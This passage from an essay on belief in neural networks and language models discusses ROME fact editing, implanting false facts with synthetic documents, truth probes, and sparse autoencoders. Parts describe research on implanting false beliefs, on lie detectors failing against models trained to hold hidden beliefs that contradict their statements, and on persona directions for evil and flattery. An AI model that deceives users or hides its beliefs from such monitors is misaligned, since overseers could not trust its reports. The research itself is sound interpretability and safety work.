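These principles refer to patterns of activity, errors, attractors and statistical dimensions, not to beliefs, and they explain how people learn and what mistakes they make. Other psychologists appeal to beliefs to explain some of the same findings about children. According to the "theory-theory", children have implicit beliefs about what causes things to have their properties, and changes in those beliefs explain changes in the children's concepts. Rogers and McClelland intend their network to explain these findings through a general learning process instead, and they complain that proponents of the theory-theory have not described a mechanism.

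If they are right, a psychologist doesn't need to assume causal beliefs to explain why a child extends a fact about pines to other plants, but the child may still have beliefs. An account of how children learn that canaries fly may well leave out the word "belief", just as an account of how ice forms can leave out the word "ice" and refer only to molecules.

The equations of Saxe and colleagues bear on the dispute about whether networks have discrete beliefs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon found that their small network had no separate part for each proposition, and concluded that it had no functionally discrete states. In the example above, the network learns the dimension for animals before it learns what separates a canary from a salmon, although both depend on the same weights. So it has states that it can gain separately. But these states aren't beliefs in single propositions. The dimension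 for animals affects the answers to every question about animals, and the network correctly answers whether a salmon can fly only because the contributions of several dimensions cancel out. If human knowledge of animals is like this, the units that people gain or lose separately are closer to categories than to beliefs.

Such a network also cannot represent who did what to whom. Saxe and colleagues list binding items to roles in events among the abilities that require more complex, nonlinear processing. The theory therefore does not explain how someone could believe that John loves Mary without believing that Mary loves John.

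Henry's belief that his keys are in the refrigerator is different because he learned it in a moment and it does not follow from any general pattern. According to the theory of two learning systems, the belief would at first depend on the hippocampus, where the patterns for different memories are supposed to overlap very little, so that storing one does not damage another. Plaut and McClelland add that even ordinary training tends to produce less overlap when a task has no regularities to exploit, though they admit that this is not well documented. These general principles give some reason to expect that Henry could lose this one belief in his sleep and keep the rest. They do not yet establish whether two such memories could both be present while only one leads to a conclusion, as in Clouseau's case.

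## Looking for separate beliefs inside language models

Language models make it possible to test whether a network can gain or lose one belief while keeping the rest. Researchers can change a model's weights and then ask it thousands of questions, which they can't do with a person. When they change one stored fact, unrelated facts should stay the same, but facts that depend on it should change too. For example, if Henry came to believe that his keys were in the car, he would stop expecting to find them in the kitchen. Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument suggests that superposed storage will make it difficult to change one fact without disturbing unrelated ones.

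### Changing one fact with ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed the best-known method for editing a single fact, Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. They began by looking for the place where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, retrieves a fact such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They ran the model three times for each fact:

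1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record its internal activity.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model will probably give a wrong answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back the clean activity for one token at one layer.

The effect of restoring the activity is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activity at layer 15 for the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect seemed to come from the middle layers' small feedforward networks, which process each token separately.

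Meng and colleagues inferred that these layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has read its name. They treated one weight matrix in such a layer, W, as a memory that turns a key (the pattern of activity for a subject) into a value (the pattern that carries what the model retrieves about it). To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first averages the subject's key, k, over a number of contexts. It then searches for a value, v, that makes the model predict "Paris" but hardly affects how it continues "Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the matrix so that k produces v:

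new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ ÷ (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C records which parts of the keys are active in ordinary text, and how strongly. The added term is the outer product of two vectors, which is what "rank-one" means. For another subject with key m, the output changes by a fraction of the change for the Space Needle:

(kᵀC⁻¹m) ÷ (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Suppose that keys have only two numbers, with k = (1, 1) and m = (1, 0). Suppose also that the first number is so active in ordinary text that C has 9 for the first number, 1 for the second, and zeros elsewhere. The fraction is then (1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 1), or 0.1. Without C it would be 0.5. ROME therefore relies mostly on what is distinctive about the Space Needle's key. As in the earlier network with two weights, an edit can change every weight in a matrix and still leave most of the other items nearly intact.

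Meng and colleagues tested this with thousands of false facts. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The last column shows how often the old answer still had the higher probability for similar subjects, such as other landmarks in Seattle.

| | New answer | New answer, question reworded | Old answer for similar subjects |
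|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary further training | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

In one example, the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The model then wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, a mistake it had made before the edit.

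These results are impressive, but the associations ROME changes are not quite beliefs. Meng and colleagues point out that the edits work in only one direction. After an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, the model still names it when asked for Seattle's landmark, because that question uses the key for Seattle. In folk psychology, a person cannot sincerely believe that the Space Needle is in Paris and also that it is Seattle's landmark.

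### Where a fact is and where an edit works

ROME's success does not establish where each fact is stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, already got right. For each fact, it measured how much restoring a layer's activity helped and how well ROME worked at that layer. If restoration reveals where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where restoration helps most. At ROME's usual layer, the correlation between the two measures was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the restoration results raised this only to 94.8%.

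ROME worked almost perfectly at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation left to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and the restoration results never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

They suggest this is because an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, so changing one layer's output can correct the total even when the original information came from other layers. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the model had a separate part for the fact. Functional discreteness doesn't require a separate part, since it concerns only whether a fact can change by itself. But the finding undermines any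 claim that ROME located a belief.

Hase and colleagues do not dismiss the restoration experiments, which show where a model carries information as it processes a sentence. The results also correctly indicated that ROME would work best at the last token of a subject's name.

### Siblings, mothers and other consequences

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, asked what else changes when an edit succeeds. One of their example edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. They counted only successful edits and, to be fair to the methods, only follow-up questions for which the model had the necessary knowledge before the edit. The table gives ROME's average accuracy with GPT-2 on four kinds of question.

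| What the question tests | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logical implication | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | 26.5% |
| Facts about the new answer | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | 37.9% |
| Facts that lead to the subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 37.7% |
| Facts that should not change | Who is Prince's mother? | 37.6% |

The methods did much better when a question merely used another name for the subject, such as Prince Roger Nelson. Accuracy on those questions was at least 86.8% for every model and method.

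The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against functional discreteness. Before the edit, the model could correctly name Prince's mother, and giving him a new sibling should not have changed that. ROME's design probably explains the failure. It computes the key from the subject's name, so a question about Prince's mother uses nearly the same key as one about his siblings and retrieves the altered value too. In most of ROME's failures, the model did not repeat its old answer. With LLaMA, a newer model, only 20.5% of a sample of failures repeated the old answer, and in the rest the model gave a wrong or irrelevant answer or none at all.

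Failing to draw conclusions is less telling, since people often fail to draw them too. But these models could often draw the right conclusions when the new fact was in the prompt. When Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the fact after the words "Imagine that", LLaMA's average accuracy was 29 percentage points higher than with ROME. So the model could reason from the fact, but the edit had not stored it in a form that allowed this.

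These were small models by current standards, and ROME did better on larger ones. But the problem remains, and researchers were still proposing remedies in papers such as *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

### Many edits and ordinary questions

Even the reported success with the edited fact itself was partly due to lenient tests. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that many researchers gave the model each correct token before asking it for the next one, so a model that got the first token of a three-token answer wrong could still score two out of three. The tests also cut off the model's output at the length of the correct answer, which hid whatever came next. One edited model, for example, correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics,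 then kept repeating his name.

Yang and colleagues collected 19,249 questions from standard tests and used six editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers. When the model had to answer in the ordinary way, the edits succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier evaluations. The success rate for ROME, one of the six methods, was 58.5%. A single edit generally left unrelated facts unchanged.

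After 1,000 edits in a row, the editing methods had an average success rate of about 10% on the edited facts, and models kept only about 21% of their correct answers to unrelated questions. ROME did far worse than average on both measures. In a smaller experiment with another method, facts from the first group of edits disappeared as the researchers added later groups.

This could happen even if each edit looked harmless on its own. Suppose each edit has a 0.2% chance of destroying any given unrelated fact. After one edit, 99.8% of those facts would survive, and most tests would not detect the loss. After 1,000 edits, only about 14% would survive (0.998¹⁰⁰⁰). One method, GRACE, avoided the damage by keeping its edits in a module outside the original weights, but its models answered only about 2% of the edited questions correctly. Superposed storage thus seems to allow one fact to change almost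 by itself, as long as few others have to change afterwards.

### How deeply a model accepts an implanted fact

A new answer may also be only a new verbal habit. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured what they call belief depth. A deeply held claim should affect related tasks, survive scrutiny and look like genuine knowledge inside the model. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights. These ranged from plausible recent events to the absurd claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

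The researchers compared three methods. The first was to state the false fact in a persuasive prompt. The second was AlphaEdit, which is newer than ROME and also edits weights directly. The third was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that described a world in which the claim was true.

To see how widely a claim affected the model's answers, the researchers gave it tasks that never mentioned the claim. A model that accepts the higher baking temperature should use it when writing software for a smart oven, and should allow for extra wear when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Claims implanted through prompts or invented documents usually affected such tasks, but claims implanted with AlphaEdit mostly did not. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a claim without the rest.

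The researchers then challenged the claims. In some tests, they told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. In others, they had a second model argue against it for four turns. The prompted model often gave up its claim, while the model trained on documents usually defended it. In a separate test, having Qwen3-32B reason longer before answering made almost no difference.

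Absurd claims were less firmly established. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked the model to find the mistake in a text about the law, it correctly said the law was false. There may be no good yes-or-no answer to whether this model believes the law. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes similar cases in people as in-between believing. For example, someone may sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but consistently act as if they were not.

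The experiment with invented documents shows that a network can acquire one false claim and use it much as it uses other knowledge. It is weaker evidence that the claim is a separate belief, because the documents also supplied supporting evidence, explanations and consequences, so training changed a whole group of related beliefs. The researchers also had to mix in 40,000 ordinary web documents and tag the invented ones, because otherwise the model tended to bring up the implanted claim in answers to unrelated questions. Corbi's view that a belief depends moderately on other beliefs fits this result better than the view that a belief is a single node a modeller can add or delete.

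### Is there an internal mark of truth?

If a model believes a claim, its internal activity might mark the claim as true whenever the model processes a sentence stating it. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell looked for such a mark by training probes on a model's activity for true and false sentences. The probes did well on new sentences, but none of these contained negations. In earlier work described in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein tested the probes on sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

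One possible explanation is that the probes detected whether the words in a sentence usually go together. "Paris", "capital" and "France" usually go together, even in a sentence that contains "not". Such a probe would be right about every plain sentence and wrong about every negated one, so it would score 50% on an equal mix of the two.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used more varied sentences in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) and found evidence that sufficiently large models do represent truth along a single direction. Their method of finding it is simple:

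truth direction = average activity for true statements − average activity for false statements

If the average activity is (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones, the direction is the difference, (2, 0). When researchers added this kind of direction to models' activity during sentence processing, the models tended to treat false statements as true. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that later layers use whatever information the direction carries.

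But what a probe detects may not be what the model believes. Slocum and colleagues trained truth probes on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied them to false claims they had implanted in models. The probes usually classified the false claim as true and the correct one as false, whether the researchers had implanted the claim by training on documents or with a persuasive prompt. Yet the prompted model often abandoned its claim under pressure. At least in that case, the probes seem to have detected what the model was treating as true for the moment.

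A more demanding test used Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model. The researchers searched for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements across 60 topics, always testing on a topic left out of training. They identified most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones that the model had learned from documents. Slocum and colleagues point out that the model may still believe a claim that a probe can pick out. One of their probes, for example, responded partly to how normal a text seemed, and the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

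*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) gives further reason for caution. The researchers asked three models to play characters who reject obvious facts, such as conspiracy theorists. They tested eight existing probes on 8,916 of the answers and found that many could not reliably identify the falsehoods. The failures were worst when the true and false answers came from the same character, so some probes had probably learned to recognise the character instead of the falsehood.

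Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, two of them probes, on 31 models. When a prompt told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on the more capable models. Both probes did much worse on 13 models whose training had given them hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. The only detector that remained strong on these was another model that read their written reasoning, with an average accuracy of 82% over lies and honest answers. The test's design contributed to this success, because Cooney had used the same kind of written reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. He concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

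### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal representation is belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the representation to be right about matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs. Otherwise it could not help explain why the model performs so well. Azaria and Mitchell's probes met this standard on their original sentences, which shows that meeting it establishes little on its own. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, where the truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe.

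By the standard of coherence, a model that gives a high probability to a sentence should give a low one to its negation, and rewording the sentence should make no difference. The representation should also cover combined sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed this standard on negated sentences. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, for example, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. But coherence alone is too weak, because claims that are true in a consistent work of fiction pass as easily as claims that are true in reality.

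Uniformity rules out a representation that works for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities, or one whose direction reverses between topics. Slocum and colleagues' ordinary truth probes did fairly well by this standard, since they transferred from general knowledge to other sets of simple statements. The results about characters suggest that many probes are not uniform across the situations in which a model speaks, and uniformity across situations matters at least as much as uniformity across topics.

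Use requires the model to rely on the representation when it generates text. The shifts along the truth direction are evidence of this. An incoherent signal would not be a belief about the world even if the model used it, so experiments on use cannot replace the other three standards.

A representation could meet all four standards without settling the dispute about discrete beliefs. The truth direction represents a judgement only about the sentence the model is processing, so it faces Ramsey, Stich and Garon's objection that patterns of activity do not last as beliefs do. Finding beliefs inside a model would require connecting the judgements that truth probes detect to the lasting information that leads to them, which fact editing changes. For example, a study could show that editing one fact changes the model's judgement of every sentence that depends on that fact and of no others.

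### A log of a model's thoughts

Most research on the insides of models describes mechanisms. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes the more ambitious goal of also interpreting these mechanisms as propositional attitudes, such as beliefs, desires and degrees of confidence. Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, argues that we understand people mainly through these attitudes and will probably have to understand AI systems in the same way. He challenges researchers to build a system for "thought logging", which would record all of an AI system's relevant attitudes as they change over time.

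A log of Inspector Clouseau's beliefs and desires might include his belief that the hotel is closed, his desire to catch the butler in a lie and, a moment later, his belief that the butler is lying. Existing methods could produce only parts of such a log for a language model. A truth probe can classify a researcher's chosen sentence as true or false, but it does not list the claims that the model is considering or detect desires. Written reasoning does list claims, and Cooney's results show that it can reveal a hidden belief, but a model need not write down everything that affects its answer.

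The programme requires a reliable way to tell one attitude from another in order to log them, but each belief need not have its own part of the network, just as temperature and pressure do not have their own parts of a gas. In Clouseau's case, the log would also have to show which of his two beliefs led to the conclusion, not just that he had both.

### Beliefs as patterns in behaviour

Dennett's view, described earlier, may make this search unnecessary. A model that designs ovens for 450°F, budgets for the extra wear and defends the figure in an argument behaves as a believer would. On this view, if attributing the belief to the model reliably predicts this behavior, the model has the belief, whether or not a probe can distinguish the claim from genuine knowledge. The first two of Slocum and colleagues' measures fit this view well, and the third would be at most a clue to how the model would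 behave in untested situations.

Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief need no internal representation. Their reason for looking inside is practical. Economists can get people to reveal how confident they are by paying them according to a rule such as

payment = $1 − (1 − x)² if the claim is true, or $1 − x² if it is false

where x is the probability that the person announces. Someone who is really 70% sure can expect 79 cents on average by saying 0.7, but only 70 cents by saying 1. Honesty therefore pays. A language model cannot receive the money and may not care about it, so the method has no grip. Herrmann and Levinstein add that models do not make long-term plans or act on the world except through text.

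That last point was reasonable in 2024 but is much weaker now, because models carry out long tasks with software tools and leave a detailed record of what they do. A better reason for looking inside is that very different states can produce the same behaviour for a while. Slocum and colleagues' prompted model and document-trained model both wrote software for the hotter oven, and they behaved differently only when challenged. The challenge was itself a test of behaviour, as a defender of Dennett can point out, but researchers cannot try every challenge, and someone who wants to detect a model's lies needs evidence before its behaviour reveals them.

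### Beliefs as parts of a role

Others think that talk of belief describes a part that the model plays. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds defended this view in *Nature* in 2023, using a game of twenty questions as an illustration. The model answers questions as if it had chosen an object, but if someone has it generate the final answer again, it may name a different object that also fits, because it had never chosen one. On their account, the model maintains a range of possible characters and produces text that suits them.

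Shanahan also argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses what training rewards with how the model succeeds. Evolution rewards reproduction, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. Tracking the truth could similarly help a model predict text.

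This reply removes one argument for the role-play view but doesn't refute the view, which describes some cases very well. A model prompted to play a conspiracy theorist does not thereby believe in the conspiracy. The persuasive prompts in Slocum and colleagues' experiment seem to have produced something similar, since the model often dropped the claim when challenged.

The view is less helpful for the model trained on documents, which kept its claim when researchers told it to say what it really believed, and used the claim in tasks where nobody had mentioned a character. If a model plays a character who believes in hot ovens in every situation and never drops the claim, calling the claim part of a role predicts the same behavior as calling it a belief.

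### Meaning, causes and discreteness

Language models provide better evidence for causal power than for the other two parts of propositional modularity. Training on documents gives a model a lasting state that affects its plans, estimates and arguments, and shifts along the truth direction affect how it treats a sentence. Language models also provide some evidence for meaning, because the effects of an implanted fact usually make sense only given the fact's content. But that evidence is less secure, since probes that seemed to detect truth have repeatedly turned out to detect something else.

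Functional discreteness has the least support. A single edit can change one answer and spare most unrelated facts, which is more than one might have expected from a network that stores many facts in the same weights. But the edit also damages other facts about the same subject and leaves the answer to the reverse question unchanged, and repeated edits damage the model. Some of these faults may come from the editing methods rather than the models, so a model could still have separate beliefs, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to change just one.

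All of these experiments concern Henry's kind of case, in which a belief is gained or lost, and Clouseau's kind remains almost untested. To test it, researchers could give a model two facts that each support the same conclusion, then trace which one contributes to the activity that produces the answer. Deleting one fact would not be enough, since the model might use the other instead.

Results like these would not settle what human memory is like. A language model learns from far more text than anyone could read, and its weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, whereas Henry learns where his keys are in a moment. Models also lack the brain's structure and evolutionary history. Studying them can show that a certain kind of storage is possible, which matters when someone has claimed that it is not, but we need evidence from people before we can conclude that human memory uses it. For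 example, if human memory retrieved facts by subject, as ROME assumes, a small brain injury that made someone wrong about Prince's siblings should often make them wrong about his mother too.

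## When a label on an internal feature is justified

When researchers call a pattern of activity in a language model "deception", "anger" or "Paris", they may be as mistaken as some of those who trained truth probes. William Ramsey, one of the three philosophers who argued that there are no beliefs if memory is a distributed network, asked the prior question of why such activity should be called a representation at all.

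In *Do Connectionist Representations Earn Their Explanatory Keep?* (1997), Ramsey concluded that the usual reasons for treating hidden units and weights as representations were inadequate, and that connectionist explanations would lose nothing if people stopped treating them that way. His 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered* compares some supposed representations to the firing pin of a gun. The pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, so it carries information about the trigger, and its movement fires the gun. But nobody needs to say that the pin represents the trigger, because the way the parts push one another already explains the shot.

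A street map, by contrast, lets someone plan a route before setting out, and the route works because the lines on the map match the streets. We need to mention this match to explain why travellers with accurate maps arrive and those with inaccurate maps get lost.

### Information, use and error

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity in a language model represents a property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. *Representation in large language models* (2025) and Herrmann and Levinstein both discuss them:

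- *Information.* The pattern carries information about the property.
- *Use.* The system uses this information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation.* The pattern could, in principle, be wrong about the property.

Almost any network meets the condition about information. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the vectors a language model computes for a sentence contain as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. Processing a sentence cannot add information about it, and loses none as long as different sentences produce different vectors. A network with random weights would usually meet the condition too, so a successful probe for a property does not show that the network has learned anything about it.

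The firing pin arguably meets the condition about use as well, but it cannot be wrong. If someone drops the gun and it goes off, the pin's movement is not an error about the trigger. By contrast, if a car's fuel gauge shows half a tank when the tank is empty, that error explains why the driver runs out of petrol.

*Representation in large language models* rejects the condition about misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure. Herrmann and Levinstein consider the condition redundant for their own purposes. Whether or not it belongs in a definition, it suggests a good experiment, in which researchers deliberately put the wrong value into a network and check whether it then errs in the way their label predicts.

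### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers often don't know in advance which properties to look for. If a layer carries more features than it has units, they cannot read the features off the units one by one either. A common solution is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that they train to rewrite the activity of a larger one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the method. The SAE approximates each vector of activity, x, as a sum of directions from a dictionary that it learns:

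x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ... + fₘdₘ + b

Here d₁ to dₘ are the directions, b is a constant vector, and f₁ to fₘ are the strengths of the directions for this particular x. Strengths are never negative, and most of them are zero. Training adjusts the dictionary, and the weights that compute the strengths, to make the following cost small on average:

(distance between x and its approximation)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + ... + fₘ)

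The number λ sets how much weight the SAE's training gives to sparsity relative to accuracy. Some versions limit the number of active directions instead of penalising their total strength.

Suppose a layer has two units, b is zero, λ is 0.5, and the dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). If x is (3, 0.2), using both directions gives a loss of 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.60. Using only the first gives 0.2² + 0.5 × 3 = 1.54, so the loss is lower when the SAE leaves out the small second number. If x is (3, 4), the SAE needs both directions, and the loss is 0.5 × 7 = 3.5.

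If we add a third direction, (0.6, 0.8), the penalty falls to 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, because the vector (3, 4) is five times this direction. If the original directions stand for "blue" and "square", the new one stands for "blue square". The SAE will use it for blue squares, although it adds no information and the network under study has not changed.

After training, researchers look at the texts that activate a direction most strongly, or have another language model summarise them, and choose a label that fits.

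### How many features does a layer have?

A complaint like Green's about unit 123 applies to SAEs, because the designer chooses how many directions the dictionary will have. This choice would matter little if larger dictionaries only added missing features to a fixed list. Some researchers hoped for such a list, whose members Leask and colleagues call canonical units. The list would have to be unique and complete, and its members could not be divisible into smaller units.

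To test this hope, they trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 directions, and also used two existing SAEs for a newer model. They inserted single directions from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the approximation improved, the direction carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, which was now being counted twice.

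Of the 1,536 directions in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary half its size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Other directions in the larger dictionaries resembled several directions in a smaller one, as a direction for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square".

They also trained a second SAE to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in a large dictionary from only 2,304 simpler ones. It used about four of these per direction. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original direction from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

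This is good evidence that dictionary size affects which features an SAE finds, but weaker evidence that "Einstein" is not a basic feature of the network. The second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions it rebuilt. Also, any direction in a plane can be written as a weighted sum of two others, so (0.6, 0.8) would break down into (1, 0) and (0, 1) whether or not the network treats Einstein as a whole. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to look at how later layers use the direction.

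### Same data, different seed

Even at a fixed size, the dictionary depends on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 directions each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The SAEs received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose then paired the directions of one SAE with those of the other, choosing the pairs to be as similar as possible overall.

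They measured similarity by the cosine between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. A pair counted as the same feature if the cosine was at least 0.7 for both the directions in the dictionary and the weights that detect them. Only 42% of the features met this threshold. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

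The threshold of 0.7 is arbitrary. In the two-unit example, "square" and "blue square" would count as the same, with a cosine of 0.8, but "blue" and "blue square" would not, with a cosine of 0.6. However, random directions in a layer with hundreds of units are nearly at right angles, so a cosine of 0.7 is very unlikely to arise by chance. Most pairs were also clearly above or below the threshold.

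At least some of the features without a counterpart were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to small groups of letters inside longer words, so someone who had trained only that SAE would not have found the legal feature.

Longer training increased the overlap, and SAEs that penalise the total strength of active directions agreed more than SAEs that fix their number. Researchers had earlier found over 90% agreement among smaller SAEs of the first type. Agreement can also mislead. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had started every SAE in a widely used collection from the same random seed, which may partly explain another group's finding that features matched across layers.

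Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer the best reply to the worry about seeds in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another SAE, across many seeds, models and dictionary sizes. The stable features were largely responsible for reconstructing the activity and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. In an artificial example with known features, different SAEs found the same low-dimensional region but divided it up differently.

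In GPT-2, for example, the activity for the names of the days of the week forms a circle, which lies in a plane. One SAE might cover part of the circle with a direction between Monday and Tuesday, and another with a direction between Tuesday and Wednesday. Only the plane would reappear reliably across SAEs, so a researcher could defend the label "day of the week" for the plane but no label for either direction.

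Leask and colleagues, and Paulo and Belrose, conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up a layer's activity, and that researchers should choose the dictionary that suits their task. This is sensible for finding and removing a model's knowledge of a dangerous topic, but it is not enough to support a claim that a model has exactly one feature for deception, or none. A dictionary may lack such a feature because it is too small, or because its training started from a random seed that didn't produce one.

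### Interpretable features in random networks

A label can also fit a feature well without being evidence of anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose learned weights they had replaced with random ones. For 100 features per SAE, a large language model described what each feature responded to, then used the description to judge whether words in a set of texts had been marked correctly.

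In the largest model, descriptions of features from the trained and random networks scored about equally well. Random versions of the smallest models did worse. In a control, the trained model received a new random vector each time a word occurred, so no feature could respond to a word consistently. The control scored near chance, which shows that the test can detect meaningless features.

Networks with random weights can pass because they still process the same word in the same way. If "furious" always enters the network as the same vector, the random weights turn it into a new vector that other text rarely produces, and an SAE can assign that vector a direction. The description "responds to the word *furious*" is then accurate, but shortening it to "anger" would be a mistake.

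Heap and colleagues found a measure that did separate the networks. For each feature, they calculated how widely its activity was spread over different words:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + ...)

where p₁ is the share of the activity that falls on one word, p₂ the share on another, and so on. A feature that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones. In random models it stayed low. The researchers therefore do not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models, only that a high average score for the descriptions doesn't establish that the features come from learning.

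In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes that use SAE features with ordinary probes on 113 data sets and found that the SAE features gave no consistent advantage. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes a similar claim in its title about the keys and values that ROME edits, which are already part of the model. If so, clear labels are not unique to SAE features, and researchers need other reasons to prefer those features.

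### When two explanations fit one network

Interpreters who agree on a network's parts can still disagree about what those parts compute. Suppose a unit turns on only when both of its inputs are on. If "on" means true, the unit computes "and". If "on" means false, its output is false only when both inputs are false, so it computes "or". Both descriptions predict the unit's behaviour perfectly, but they attribute different rules to it.

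In their experiments, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*) found overwhelming ambiguity in how a network can be explained. Several different parts of a network could reproduce its behaviour, and one part could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could pass the usual causal tests on the same network, and a single algorithm could match different regions of the network's activity.

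One reply they discuss is again pragmatic. If an explanation lets researchers predict and control the network, perhaps it need not be the only one. They also mention the proposal that an explanation should satisfy several independent criteria. This seems more promising, since it can rule out rival explanations that pass a single test. In the example of "and" and "or", "and" is the better label if other evidence shows that an input turns on when a picture contains a cat, and that a later part of the network uses the output as a sign of a cat and a dog together.

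This works only if the interpretation of the inputs and outputs is independently justified. For language models it often is, because the inputs and outputs are words whose meanings people already know. Labels are harder to justify for activity further from the inputs and outputs, and "deception" and "anger" are labels for activity in the middle of the network.

### Directions for traits and emotions

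Researchers can look for such directions more directly by comparing two kinds of text. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues did this for three traits: evil, flattery and a tendency to make up facts. They asked a model the same questions under instructions that either encouraged or discouraged a trait, averaged the model's internal activity in each case, and subtracted one average from the other, as in the search for a truth direction.

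The examples used to find a direction cannot also confirm its label, so the label needed separate tests. When the researchers added the direction to the model's internal activity, its answers showed more of the trait. They also trained models further on various kinds of flawed data and measured how far this moved the activity along each direction. The movement correlated strongly with how much of the trait the retrained models showed, at between 0.76 and 0.97. Movement along the direction for a different trait gave correlations between 0.34 and 0.86.

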